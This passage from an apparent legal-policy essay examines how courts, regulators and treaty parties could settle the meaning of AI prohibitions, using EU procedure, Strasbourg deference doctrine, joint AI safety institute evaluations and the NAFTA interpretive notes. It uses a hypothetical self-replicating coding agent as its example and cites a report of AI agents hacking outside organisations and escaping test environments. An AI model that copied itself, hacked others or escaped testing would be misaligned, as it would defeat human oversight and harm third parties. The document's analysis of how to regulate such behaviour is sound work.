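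The exception for clear rules is the easiest to abuse, since a judge who is sure of one reading will not notice that a judge abroad is equally sure of the opposite. *CILFIT* therefore required judges to be convinced that the matter would be just as obvious to the courts of other member states and to the Court of Justice. It also required them to compare the language versions, which few judges could do in full.

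In 2021 Advocate General Michal Bobek proposed replacing this test when he advised the Court on *Consorzio Italian Management*. Under his proposal, courts would refer a question of interpretation if it was general, had more than one reasonable answer, and had not been settled by existing rulings. The Court kept its exceptions but made them more practical. Judges need not examine every language version, though they must consider differences between versions that they know about. They must be especially careful when other courts have read the rule differently, and a court that refuses to refer must explain which exception applies.

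*Centro Petroli Roma* added that judges need not prove that foreign courts would agree with them, but must explain why those courts would also find the reading obvious. Judges who give reasons for refusing to refer a question cannot be held personally liable merely for the refusal. Under these tests, a supreme court hearing the headset case would struggle to call the answer obvious when the Commission and a national authority appear to disagree.

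The rule is stricter when a party attacks the validity of an EU law. In *Foto-Frost* (1987), the Court held that no national court may declare an EU act invalid. Even the most junior judge who thinks an act is invalid has to refer the question. If an app company argued that the ban on AI-made intimate images was disproportionate, a national court could reject the argument, but only the Court of Justice could declare the ban invalid.

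National courts can still avoid referring questions to the Court of Justice. French courts sent only 17 questions in 2025 and Bulgarian courts 42, although France has about ten times as many people. Danish courts sent seven and Cypriot courts none, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). These figures do not count unlawful refusals, and a few waves of litigation can distort them. Italian courts sent the most questions, 110, but half of them arrived in February, and Gaudissart, in *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, attributes the high total largely to asylum cases. But in 2018 the Court held for the first time that a member state, France, had broken the treaty because its highest court had failed to refer a question.

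### Seventeen months

The Court took 16.9 months on average to give a preliminary ruling in 2025, down from 17.2 months in 2024. Its urgent procedure averaged 3.4 months, but it covers only fields such as asylum, child abduction and criminal justice, and the Court used it in four cases. A dispute over police face recognition might qualify if somebody were in custody, but one over workplace headsets would not. Gaudissart reports that judges or parties sought faster treatment in 88 cases in 2025 and that very few received it.

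A reform has shortened the wait for some other questions. Since October 2024 the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, has answered questions in six technical fields: value added tax, excise duties, the Customs Code, tariff classification, compensation for air and other passengers, and emissions trading. It took 6.2 months on average in 2025. That average makes the new system look faster than it is, because the General Court received 65 questions that year and finished only 16, and the first cases a court finishes tend to be the quick ones. The AI Act is not among the six fields, so questions about its prohibitions still go to the slower Court of Justice.

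To see what the wait would mean for the coding agent, suppose the EU had enacted the self-replication ban word for word, and a national regulator, adopting the safety institute's reading, ordered the company to withdraw the agent. The company sues. The judge establishes the facts, then asks whether "capable" covers abilities that safeguards suppress, how to tell whether an improvement is "significant", and whether the customers' acceptance counts as "explicit" authorisation.

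The Court might answer that "capable" includes any ability an ordinary user could restore, and that "explicit" requires approval of a particular kind of change. Every regulator in the Union could apply both answers the next day. On "significantly", the Court would probably list factors to weigh, since judges rarely supply a number that legislators left out. Regulators would then disagree less, but they would still disagree about marginal cases. The national judge would still have to decide whether an ordinary user could remove this company's safeguards. In the meantime, an agent that gains one percentage point a month would have gained about seventeen points. Customers could keep using it only if the judge had suspended the regulator's order.

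The Court could also get "capable" wrong. If it decided that only the product as sold matters, laboratories in all 27 countries could build self-replicating systems. A single regulator's mistake would have affected only one country, and its neighbours could have learned from it. The procedure offers some protection, since every member state may submit arguments before the Court rules, and a later judge can refer the question again with new evidence. Legislators can also amend the text, sometimes quickly. The ban on AI-made intimate images took less than three months to go from political agreement to law. But no later correction would retrieve a system that had already copied itself across the internet. This is a good reason to let regulators handle some cases before the Court commits everyone to one reading.

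### The first questions about the AI Act

Two known references to the Court of Justice invoke the AI Act, and neither concerns the prohibitions in Article 5. Both come from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria.

In C-806/24, a telephone company, Yettel Bulgaria, is suing a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025), the customer replies that software calculated the charges and that he has a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers certain decisions made with high-risk AI. The judge sent the Court of Justice of the European Union 17 questions, which appear in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). Seven cite the AI Act. One asks whether a court may demand the company's source code, and another whether lawyers or senior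 judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must be involved when such a system is used. Several questions mention Article 5 of two consumer protection directives, not Article 5 of the AI Act.

The judge later sent the Court a second set of questions in the same dispute. The Court rejected them in December 2025 because the judge had given too little information about why the answers were needed, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

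The other reference, C-245/25, arose from a dispute between two insurers. A court expert had used software to prepare a report. The software simulates road accidents, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026). The judge asks whether the software is a "high-risk AI system", a category that includes AI used to help judicial authorities interpret facts and law. The judge also asks how far the expert must explain the algorithm, and whether a national court may refer questions about provisions that do not apply yet. The case was still pending in August 2026.

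EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* suggests that the Court could borrow from *SCHUFA*, a 2023 privacy ruling. In that case, a credit agency calculated a score and a bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A court that applied similar reasoning to Article 5 might ask how heavily a manager relied on the smile counts that Danish guidance tolerates.

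In May 2026, Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, knew of only two cases in which a court had referred questions about the Act to the EU Court of Justice, and doubted that either could yet succeed under Article 86. Both referrals were made before August 2026, when that article was due to start applying under the Act as adopted in 2024. Article 5 already applies, but a court that referred a question about it now could expect an answer around May 2028.

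### The Commission's faster route

The AI Act contains a quicker way to settle disagreements between national authorities. Under Article 79, as adopted in 2024, an authority that finds a system in breach orders the company to correct or withdraw it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority restricts the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.

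The other authorities then have 30 days to object if the case concerns a prohibited practice, or three months for other breaches. If neither they nor the Commission objects, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take matching action. If one authority objects, Article 81 sends the dispute to the Commission, which consults the company and the authority that imposed the measure. The Commission must decide within 60 days of the original notification for prohibited practices, or six months for other breaches. If it approves the measure, every member state must restrict the system. Otherwise, the authority that imposed the measure must withdraw it.

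If Denmark banned the headset and Sweden objected, the Commission could settle the matter in two months instead of seventeen. The procedure favours strict readings, because a ban applies across the Union if nobody objects. A decision to leave a product alone does not trigger the procedure, so a lenient reading stands until an authority somewhere acts against the same product.

The Commission is a less detached judge than a court because it would be applying its own guidelines and also enforces parts of the Act. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, which make the final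 ruling. A decision under Article 81 settles only whether one national measure was justified, though other authorities would probably follow it for similar products.

### Why no world court answers such questions

Two presidents of the International Court of Justice proposed something similar for all of international law. In October 1999, Stephen Schwebel told the United Nations General Assembly that other international tribunals might ask his court for advisory opinions on points important to the law's unity. His successor, Gilbert Guillaume, renewed the proposal a year later and warned of forum shopping and contradictory judgments.

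The United Nations Charter was an obstacle because it allows only the General Assembly, the Security Council and UN bodies authorised by the Assembly to request advisory opinions. A trade or human rights tribunal would have had to send its question through a political body, and Schwebel suggested a special committee of the Assembly. Judges would then have needed diplomats' permission to ask about a pending case, and the opinion would not have bound them. The UN had tried a similar procedure on a small scale from 1955, when a committee of governments gained the power to ask the Court to review judgments of the UN's staff tribunal. That procedure produced three opinions in forty years before the Assembly abolished it.

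Other tribunals also had little reason to accept a lower rank. States had created many of them because they wanted specialist judges or faster procedures than the World Court offered. Rosalyn Higgins, who later became the Court's president, objected that such proposals tried to restore an old order and ignored why states had moved away from it. EU members, by contrast, accepted their common court as part of joining a union that benefits them in many other ways.

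The states that matter most for AI are especially unlikely to accept a final interpreter. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only Britain accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States and China both joined the Genocide Convention with reservations against the clause that sends disputes to the Court. Both might refuse to join an AI treaty with a compulsory court, and a ban on self-replication that covered neither country would not apply to most of the leading developers.

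Smaller groups of states could still go further by agreement. Britain has left the EU, but the withdrawal treaty lets British courts put questions about citizens' rights to the EU's Court of Justice for a limited period. The High Court in London sent the first such question in October 2025. At the global level, the UN General Assembly has authorised the International Atomic Energy Agency to request advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice, and it could authorise an AI inspectorate to do the same. The red-line treaty could then make those opinions binding. A 1946 convention on the UN's immunities already makes the Court's opinions decisive in disputes between the UN and its members.

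## The case for mutual deference between interpreters

Bodies of equal rank can avoid many conflicts without a higher authority if each presumes that the others do their work adequately and steps in only when they fail. Countries treat foreign driving licences roughly this way. French police don't make a Polish tourist retake the driving test, but they can still stop one who drives dangerously. A regulator could likewise accept a foreign counterpart's decision on an AI system unless the decision was clearly inadequate. Governments give up less under this arrangement than under a common court, because each body keeps the power to set the presumption aside. They also avoid paying thirty teams to examine the same product.

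### The Bosphorus presumption

In 1993 Irish officials impounded an aircraft that a Turkish charter company, Bosphorus Airways, had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline. A European Community regulation implementing United Nations sanctions required them to. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the regulation covered a plane leased by an innocent company, and the Court said that it did. Bosphorus then complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg that Ireland had violated its right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights.

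If the Strasbourg judges had fully reviewed the seizure, they would in effect have been reviewing EU law, although the EU has never joined the Convention. But if they had declined to review it at all, states could have escaped the Convention by handing their powers to an international organisation.

In its Grand Chamber judgment *Bosphorus Airways v. Ireland* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights adopted a presumption of equivalent protection. If an organisation protects fundamental rights about as well as the Convention does, the Court presumes that a state respects the Convention when it merely carries out its obligations to that organisation. The protection has to be comparable, not identical, and it includes both the rights and the courts that enforce them. An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that protection in the particular case was "manifestly deficient", and the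 Convention then outweighs the interest in international cooperation. Bosphorus could not show this, and Ireland won.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Leading judgments on EU Law*, the presumption applies only if the national authorities had no discretion and the full potential of the EU's own system of review was used. These conditions make sense because a state that had a choice is responsible for what it chose, and if nobody put the question to the EU's court, there is no ruling to defer to. Ireland met both conditions, since the regulation left it no choice and its judges had made a preliminary reference.

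### Michaud, Avotiņš and the first rebuttal

The second condition mattered in *Michaud v. France* (2012). A French lawyer objected to rules that made lawyers report clients they suspected of money laundering. France had adopted the rules under an EU directive, which sets a goal but lets each state choose the means, and its highest administrative court had refused to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Strasbourg judges therefore dropped the presumption and reviewed the rules themselves, but still upheld them.

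In *Avotiņš v. Latvia* (2016), the Strasbourg judges relaxed the second condition. Latvia had enforced a Cypriot judgment against a man who said he was never properly summoned to the trial. The Latvian court had not referred a question to the EU's Court of Justice, but he had not asked it to, and the judges did not want to apply the condition too formally. They also set a limit on mutual recognition, the EU principle that member states accept each other's judicial decisions. If someone makes a serious and substantiated complaint that protection of their rights is manifestly deficient, and EU law offers no remedy, the national court must examine it. Avotiņš lost because he could have challenged the judgment in Cyprus.

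The first successful rebuttal came in 2021, almost sixteen years after *Bosphorus*. France had surrendered two Romanians, Bivolaru and Moldovan, to Romania under European arrest warrants. In Moldovan's case, the European Court of Human Rights held that the French judges had solid evidence of a real risk of inhuman prison conditions and "could not simply defer" to what Romanian officials told them. eucrim's *EAW Cannot Be Automatically Executed* notes that the judgment's principles cover every EU scheme of mutual recognition.

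The presumption did not apply to Bivolaru, because France's Court of Cassation had refused to ask the Court of Justice how his refugee status affected the warrant. The Strasbourg judges examined his complaint in full and rejected it. The other applicant won even though the presumption applied to him, which suggests that the quality of the evidence can matter more than whether the presumption applies.

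The ruling also shows how hard it is to define discretion. Assessing the risk to Moldovan required French judges to exercise judgment, but the Strasbourg court found that EU law strictly limited their task and left them no autonomous choice (Strasbourg Observers, 2021). Pergantis's *Recalibrating the ‘Strict Obligations’ Requirement of the Bosphorus Doctrine of Equivalent Protection* describes this line of cases as logically consistent but unfair to applicants.

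### Germany's conditional deference

Germany's Constitutional Court had used deference as a bargaining tool decades earlier. In a 1974 case about export deposits for maize, it said it would review European law against German fundamental rights "so long as" (*solange*) the Community had no adequate catalogue of rights. This threatened the Court of Justice's claim that European law takes priority over national law in every member state. Over the next twelve years, the Court of Justice developed its case law on fundamental rights, and the Community's political institutions formally committed themselves to respecting those rights. In 1986 the German judges reversed the presumption and said they would not review European law so long as the Court of Justice generally protected rights to an essentially equal standard, even though the Community still had no written catalogue.

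The German judges' threat probably helped, but it wasn't the only cause, because the Court of Justice had already begun to recognise fundamental rights in 1969. The threat was credible because the judges could have made European law unenforceable in the Community's largest economy. They also said what would satisfy them, so the Court of Justice knew how to earn their deference.

That deference broke down in May 2020. The European Central Bank had bought more than €2 trillion of bonds, mostly government debt, and the German judges had asked the Court of Justice whether the bank had exceeded its powers. The Court approved the programme in 2018. The German judges rejected its reasoning as incomprehensible because, in their view, the Court had barely examined whether the economic side effects were proportionate. They declared that the Court had itself exceeded its powers, and that Germany's central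 bank would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank justified the purchases within three months.

The bank supplied documents, the German parliament accepted them, and the purchases continued. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 but dropped them that December, after the government affirmed that EU law takes priority. The German court had promised to intervene only when an EU body manifestly exceeded its powers, and it decided for itself that this had happened. When two equals disagree about whether one of them has failed, a presumption can't settle the disagreement. This case concerned the limits of EU powers, but the same weakness applies to fundamental rights.

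### A tribunal that waited

One body can also defer to another by waiting for it to rule. In the MOX Plant dispute, Ireland took Britain to an arbitral tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea over the nuclear facility at Sellafield. The tribunal suspended the case in June 2003 because the EU's Court of Justice might have exclusive jurisdiction over it. The arbitrators cited mutual respect between courts and the risk of conflicting decisions. In 2006 the Court of Justice confirmed that it had exclusive jurisdiction and held that Ireland had broken EU law by suing elsewhere. Ireland withdrew its claim, and the tribunal closed the case in 2008.

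The tribunal avoided a contradiction, but no court ever decided whether Britain had violated the law of the sea, and the plant kept operating. An AI regulator that waits for a foreign counterpart while a system stays on sale is in effect allowing the sale. The arbitrators reduced this problem by keeping in place interim measures that required the two governments to cooperate. A regulator could similarly restrict a system until the other body decides.

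### The EU's unfinished accession to the Convention

Since 2009, the EU's treaties have required it to join the European Convention on Human Rights. If it joined, people could bring complaints against the EU itself in Strasbourg, and the two courts would depend less on a presumption. But in December 2014, the Court of Justice found in Opinion 2/13 that the draft accession agreement was incompatible with the EU treaties. FRA, the EU's rights agency, counts 11 issues that negotiators had to resolve. One was deference among the member states. EU law normally requires them to presume that they each respect fundamental rights, and the Court feared that accession would make them check each other.

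Talks resumed in 2020, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a revised draft in March 2023. According to Glas's *Friendly Settlements and Unilateral Declarations in Cases Involving EU law* (2025), the draft settles every issue except the treatment of EU foreign and security policy. The Commission has since asked the Court of Justice whether the draft is compatible with the EU treaties, a request that was on the agenda of the member states' ambassadors in February 2026 (Council of the EU, *Opinion procedure before the Court of Justice (1/25)*, 2026). Even if the Court approves the draft, the EU and all 46 members of the Convention would have to ratify it to formalize the relationship between two courts that have deferred to each other for two decades.

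### When one AI safety institute can rely on another

Suppose Britain's AI safety institute tests the coding agent and reports that the agent cannot copy itself. Japan's institute then has to decide whether to accept the finding or repeat the test.

Japan's institute should first check that the British team answered the same question. If the British team tested the product as sold, but Japan interprets "capable" to include abilities that safeguards suppress, the finding is irrelevant to Japan even if it is accurate. The two institutes also need to be referring to the same version of the model. An institute that accepts an unexplained finding of "not crossed" may adopt another country's interpretation of the prohibition without noticing.

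The second Strasbourg condition also carries over, since Japan needs to know that the British team used its powers of review. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that without capability elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full abilities, evaluators may miss abilities that a model has but does not display under default settings. One well-documented example is enough to show that an agent copied itself, but the reliability of a finding that it cannot depends on how thoroughly the evaluators searched. Japan should therefore ask for more evidence before accepting a negative finding than a positive one.

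Independence matters too. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to AI companies with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators whose pay doesn't depend on their findings and who disclose their methods and the access they had. Institutes could reasonably expect the same of each other.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), known until December 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. The members have published three rounds of joint tests, which are the best available evidence on whether they could rely on each other's results.

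### How far method moved the scores

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports these scores, in percent:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
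| School mathematics, after joint debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first mathematics results had nearly three times as many wrong answers as the US team's. The teams compared their code and logs, and traced the differences to how their software extracted answers from the model's output and how much text it let the model write. The gap in reading comprehension came from deliberate choices. The US team told the model to reason step by step and gave it detailed instructions, while the other teams gave it basic ones.

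These figures show what could happen if a red line depended on a score, though school mathematics is not itself a red line. If the threshold had been 95%, only the US would at first have found that the model crossed it. After the debugging, Singapore would have agreed, but Britain's score, which had a margin of error of 0.6 points, would still have fallen just short.

The second round covered safety in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, put them to two models, and had both people and an AI judge grade the answers. The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones, and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, an answer opened with a warning and then gave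 harmful information, and the AI judge accepted it because of the warning.

The law that graders had in mind also affected the results. Canada's team assessed Cantonese answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts designed to test malicious use were no longer valid tests under Canadian law. Institutes can use the same dataset and still disagree about which requests a model should refuse.

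The third round, in 2025, tested AI agents. For fraud and leaks of sensitive information, institutes tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages and used two AI judges to grade them. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification. Human graders failed them for carrying out part of the task, while some AI judges passed them because they hadn't finished it. Regulators would face the same question of whether a partial act counts if an agent copied half of its weights to another machine and then asked permission to continue.

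In the cybersecurity part of the round, the British, Australian and EU teams varied the test settings for two other models. Most changes had little effect. Removing one tool or rewording the instructions barely altered success rates, and doubling an agent's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. One model solved about two-thirds of the tasks on one set of hacking exercises and about a tenth on a harder set. Raising the randomness of that model's output from its lowest to its highest setting cut its average score on the easier set by 39%. Faults in the test environment may also have hidden some ability, as Seah and colleagues found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

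In its first best-practice guide, published in July 2026, NAAIMES asks evaluators to score outputs by the same criteria but lets them vary how they prompt a model, depending on what they want to learn. This is sensible, but the guide excludes interpreting results and testing agents, and a finding on self-replication would need both. After meeting in Seoul that month, the network's members planned further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

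### Errors that spread

Deference, like a common court, can spread one body's mistake to all the others. In the mathematics test, for example, the institutes found the fault in Singapore's first result because all three had run the same test. If the US and Britain had deferred to Singapore, the network would have recorded 89.9%, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the missing six points.

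Suppose each institute has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If nine institutes accept the first one's negative finding, the chance that all ten miss it is still 10%. One fully independent retest would reduce that chance to 1%. The real gain would be smaller, because institutes share benchmarks and software and so tend to miss the same things. But most of the benefit comes from the first retest, so there is little need for all ten to repeat the work.

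Even a careful body can mislead those who read only its conclusions. The detailed results of the third round show that higher randomness hurt Model E and left Model F largely unaffected, but the list of key findings at the end of the same report swaps the two models. An institute that relied on the list would adjust its tests for the wrong model.

Deference can also hide a weak interpreter. An institute with few staff and poor access to models will seldom find that anything crosses a line, and if its peers presume that its work is adequate, its record will look clean. Six judges of the European Court of Human Rights raised a similar concern in *Bosphorus*. In a separate opinion, they agreed with the outcome but questioned the majority's use of a general review of the EU's system to establish equivalence. They also thought that "manifestly deficient" set a low standard compared with the Court's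 usual scrutiny. Georg Ress, another judge on the Court, argued that a formal system of protection was not enough, and that protection was manifestly deficient if nobody had adequately reviewed the particular case.

Institutes could answer much of this objection by retesting a random sample of the findings they accept and publishing any differences. A weak institute would then risk losing its peers' deference, much as the Court of Justice did after 1974, and would know what it had to improve. However, a second team should always test whether a system can copy itself before anyone relies on the first team's finding, because regulators may be unable to withdraw a system that has done so.

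## The case for letting the treaty parties settle the meaning

The states that made a prohibition could correct courts and regulators that misread it, just as a person who gives an instruction can explain what it meant. Since these states' consent made the treaty binding, their shared understanding should carry special weight. A joint interpretation can also be faster than an amendment, which may need approval from every party's parliament.

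But someone who explains an instruction may really be changing it, especially once a dispute has begun. A treaty also has many authors, and they may have chosen a vague word because they couldn't agree on a clear one.

### Agreement and practice after signature

The Vienna Convention's general rule of interpretation includes two elements that the parties create after they conclude a treaty. Article 31(3)(a) covers subsequent agreements between the parties on how to interpret or apply the treaty. Article 31(3)(b) covers subsequent practice, which is conduct in applying the treaty that shows the parties agree on its meaning. The International Law Commission explained both in thirteen conclusions, *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), which the UN General Assembly (2018) annexed to a resolution of the same name.

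The repatriation of prisoners of war shows how practice can soften a treaty's text. The 1949 Geneva Convention requires states to send prisoners home without delay once the fighting ends. Its drafters gave no weight to the prisoners' wishes, so that captors could not use those wishes as an excuse for delay. But the Red Cross takes part in repatriations only if it can ask prisoners privately whether they want to go, and warring parties have accepted this condition. The International Law Commission concluded that this practice suggests the duty to repatriate is not absolute, but it did not conclude that states may never send a prisoner home by force.

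Practice could shape a ban on self-replicating AI in the same way. The conduct of a state's regulators, legislators and courts counts as practice, but a company's conduct does not. If one country's regulator allowed the coding agent, and the other governments knew but stayed silent when circumstances called for a reaction, their silence could count as acceptance. Governments that favour a strict reading would therefore have to object to lenient decisions abroad, even when the product never reached their own markets.

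The Commission calls these agreements and practices "authentic" means of interpretation because they come from the parties themselves. But they are not conclusive. A court must weigh them together with the treaty's text and purpose, and their weight depends partly on how clear and specific they are. In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, for example, the International Court of Justice examined resolutions that the whaling commission's members had approved by consensus. The resolutions called on states to consider whether research could succeed without killing whales. The Court held that this did not establish a rule against lethal methods whenever non-lethal ones were available.

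The Commission also presumes that parties who agree on a reading intend to interpret the treaty, not to amend it, so anyone who alleges a disguised amendment must rebut that presumption. The parties can strengthen their position further by agreeing that an interpretation will be binding. The Commission cites the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) as an example.

### The NAFTA note of July 2001

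Canada, Mexico and the United States applied NAFTA from 1994 until a new agreement replaced it in 2020. Chapter 11 let investors from one country sue the government of another before a panel of arbitrators. Article 1105 promised their investments "treatment in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". The governments took this to mean the minimum that customary law guarantees to foreigners, which is a low standard. In 1926 a claims commission considered Mexico's failure to catch the killers of an American mine superintendent. It held that a state breaks international law only through conduct such as outrage, bad faith or wilful neglect of duty.

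Three panels read Article 1105 more generously. In August 2000 the panel in *Metalclad* found that Mexico had breached it by failing to give an American waste company clear and predictable rules for a landfill, although the duty of transparency came from elsewhere in NAFTA. That November, in *S.D. Myers*, two of three arbitrators held that Canada had breached Article 1105 largely because it had breached a separate ban on discriminating against foreign investors.

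The third panel heard a claim by Pope & Talbot, an American lumber company with mills in British Columbia. Canada had given the company a quota for exports to the United States, and Canadian officials then treated it harshly while checking its records. In the NAFTA Arbitral Tribunal's *Award on the Merits of Phase 2* (April 2001), the panel held that investors were entitled to fairness in addition to whatever international law required. This is an odd reading of "including", which would normally make fairness part of what international law required. The arbitrators relied on other investment treaties, which made fairness a separate duty, and doubted that the three countries had meant to offer each other less.

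The governments responded 112 days later, when their three trade ministers, sitting as the NAFTA Free Trade Commission, issued the *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001). The ministers declared that Article 1105 prescribes the customary minimum standard and that "fair and equitable treatment" requires nothing beyond it, which rejected the reading in *Pope & Talbot*. They also declared that a breach of another NAFTA provision, or of another treaty, does not establish a breach of Article 1105, which rejected the reasoning in the other two cases. Finally, they denied that NAFTA imposed any general duty of confidentiality on the parties to a case, and promised to publish the case documents.

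Under Article 1131(2) of NAFTA, an interpretation by the Free Trade Commission "shall be binding" on Chapter 11 tribunals. Without that clause, arbitrators would only have had to take the Commission's note into account, and the *Pope & Talbot* panel might well have kept its own reading.

### An amendment in disguise?

The note reached the *Pope & Talbot* arbitrators while they still had to decide on damages. They were displeased because Canada was the defendant, and its trade minister had just signed a statement about the rule Canada had broken. Canada had also failed to produce documents on the negotiating history when the panel first asked for them, which made it harder to check whether the governments were restating their original intention.

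In the *Award in Respect of Damages* (2002), the arbitrators wrote that if they had to choose, they would call the note an amendment. Their textual argument was that Article 1105 refers to international law, which includes treaties as well as custom, while the note refers only to custom. But they decided they did not have to choose, because the officials' conduct breached even the customary standard. Canada therefore still lost the case, which had helped to prompt the note. According to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* case page, the company had claimed $500 million and won $527,000.

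Later panels were more willing to accept the note. In *ADF Group v. United States* (2003), a Canadian steel company lost its challenge to a rule that required American steel in a Virginia highway project. The arbitrators held that no source on what the parties meant could be more authoritative than all the parties speaking together, and they declined to examine whether the note was a disguised amendment. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian methanol producer lost its claim for about $970 million over California's ban on a petrol additive. Canada intervened to defend the note in its *Third Submission of Canada Pursuant to NAFTA Article 1128*. The panel classified the note as a subsequent agreement under the Vienna Convention and added that the parties were free to amend their treaty in any case.

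Legal scholar Charles Brower's *Why the FTC Notes of Interpretation Constitute a Partial Amendment* defends the *Pope & Talbot* panel's view. His objection has some force against *ADF*. NAFTA required each country to approve amendments through its own legal procedures. If a tribunal may never ask whether an interpretation is really an amendment, three ministers can change the treaty without their legislatures. But a tribunal that may ask can use the question to protect its own mistakes. A reasonable test is whether an honest interpreter could have reached the ministers' reading from the original text. The note probably passes, because governments had long used similar wording to refer to the customary standard.

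The note also shifted part of the disagreement to what custom required. Two panels that accepted the note as binding came to different conclusions. In *Glamis Gold v. United States* (2009), the panel held that conduct still had to be as shocking as the 1926 test required to count as a breach. Nine months later, the panel in *Merrill & Ring v. Canada* decided that custom had expanded to cover unreasonable treatment generally.

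### Pending cases

Like a court's ruling, a joint interpretation normally applies to earlier conduct. But unlike a court, a government may have a stake in the case. It may be the defendant, as Canada was, or own shares in the company under investigation.

Newer treaties handle this more carefully. The trade agreement that the EU and Canada signed in 2016 lets a joint committee issue interpretations that bind the agreement's investment tribunal from a date the committee chooses. The EU's Court of Justice approved the arrangement in 2019 on the understanding that an interpretation would not affect disputes that investors had already brought. In 2024 the committee issued an interpretation that clarified fair and equitable treatment and protected governments' room for climate policy. The tribunal had not yet started work, so the interpretation affected no pending cases.

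For AI prohibitions, the date from which an agreed interpretation applies may depend on the remedy. Suppose the coding agent's maker relied for a year on the market regulator's lenient reading, and the parties then adopted the safety institute's strict one. Fining the company for that year would be unfair. But regulators should be able to order the company to withdraw the agent immediately, since the danger doesn't depend on whether the company acted in good faith.

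### When the parties disagree

The three NAFTA governments found it easy to agree because investors could sue all of them, and a narrow reading of Article 1105 protected each one. Governments in an AI treaty would more often have conflicting interests. A state that is home to a leading developer might favour the industry ministry's reading of the self-replication ban, while a state with no such developer might prefer the safety institute's. If a joint interpretation needs everyone's consent, the first state can block it.

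Majority voting is the obvious remedy, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) allows it. Under Article IX:2 of its founding agreement, members can adopt an authoritative interpretation by a three-fourths majority, or about 125 governments, as long as they don't use this power to undermine the rules on amendment. They have never used it since the WTO began in 1995. Members customarily decide by consensus, and a government that expects to be outvoted on one issue has reason not to weaken that custom by calling for a vote on another.

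The members have sometimes achieved a similar result informally. In 2001 their ministers declared that the "reasonable interval" a state must leave between publishing a technical regulation and enforcing it is normally at least six months. The United States later began enforcing a ban on clove cigarettes three months after publishing it, and Indonesia complained. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the declaration did not meet the formal requirements of Article IX:2. But it treated the declaration as a subsequent agreement on the phrase's meaning, applied the six-month figure, and ruled against the United States on this point.

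Some of the parties can also agree on a meaning, but a tribunal may not give their statement much weight. In 2019 most EU governments declared that investors from one member state could not use the Energy Charter Treaty to sue another member state. Arbitrators in *Eskosol v. Italy* gave the declaration little weight, partly because the treaty had parties outside the EU that had not joined the declaration. The EU and 26 of its members issued a similar declaration in 2024.

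The parties might instead agree too readily. The NAFTA note reduced what the governments owed to investors, who had no say in it. States competing to build advanced AI might likewise agree that "capable" excludes any ability that safeguards suppress, since each would gain some freedom for its own laboratories, and the people the ban protects would have no vote. This is especially serious for a red line, which should hold even when the parties find it inconvenient. A treaty could reduce the risk by letting a majority of the parties adopt joint interpretations that tighten the ban, while requiring a formal amendment to loosen it. Interpreters might still disagree about whether some changes tighten the ban, but the easy cases would be clear.

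### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Few AI instruments have a body that could issue a joint interpretation. The declarations from the international AI summits are not legally binding and create no such body. The AI Act gives the EU's legislators no way to interpret it except by amending it.

The closest example is the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2024). The Council of Europe is a 46-member organisation, separate from the EU, that also oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. Under Article 23 of the AI convention, a Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives, may make "specific recommendations concerning the interpretation and application" of the text. The Council of Europe says in its explanatory report that these recommendations are not legally binding, but it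 expects the parties to take them into account in good faith.

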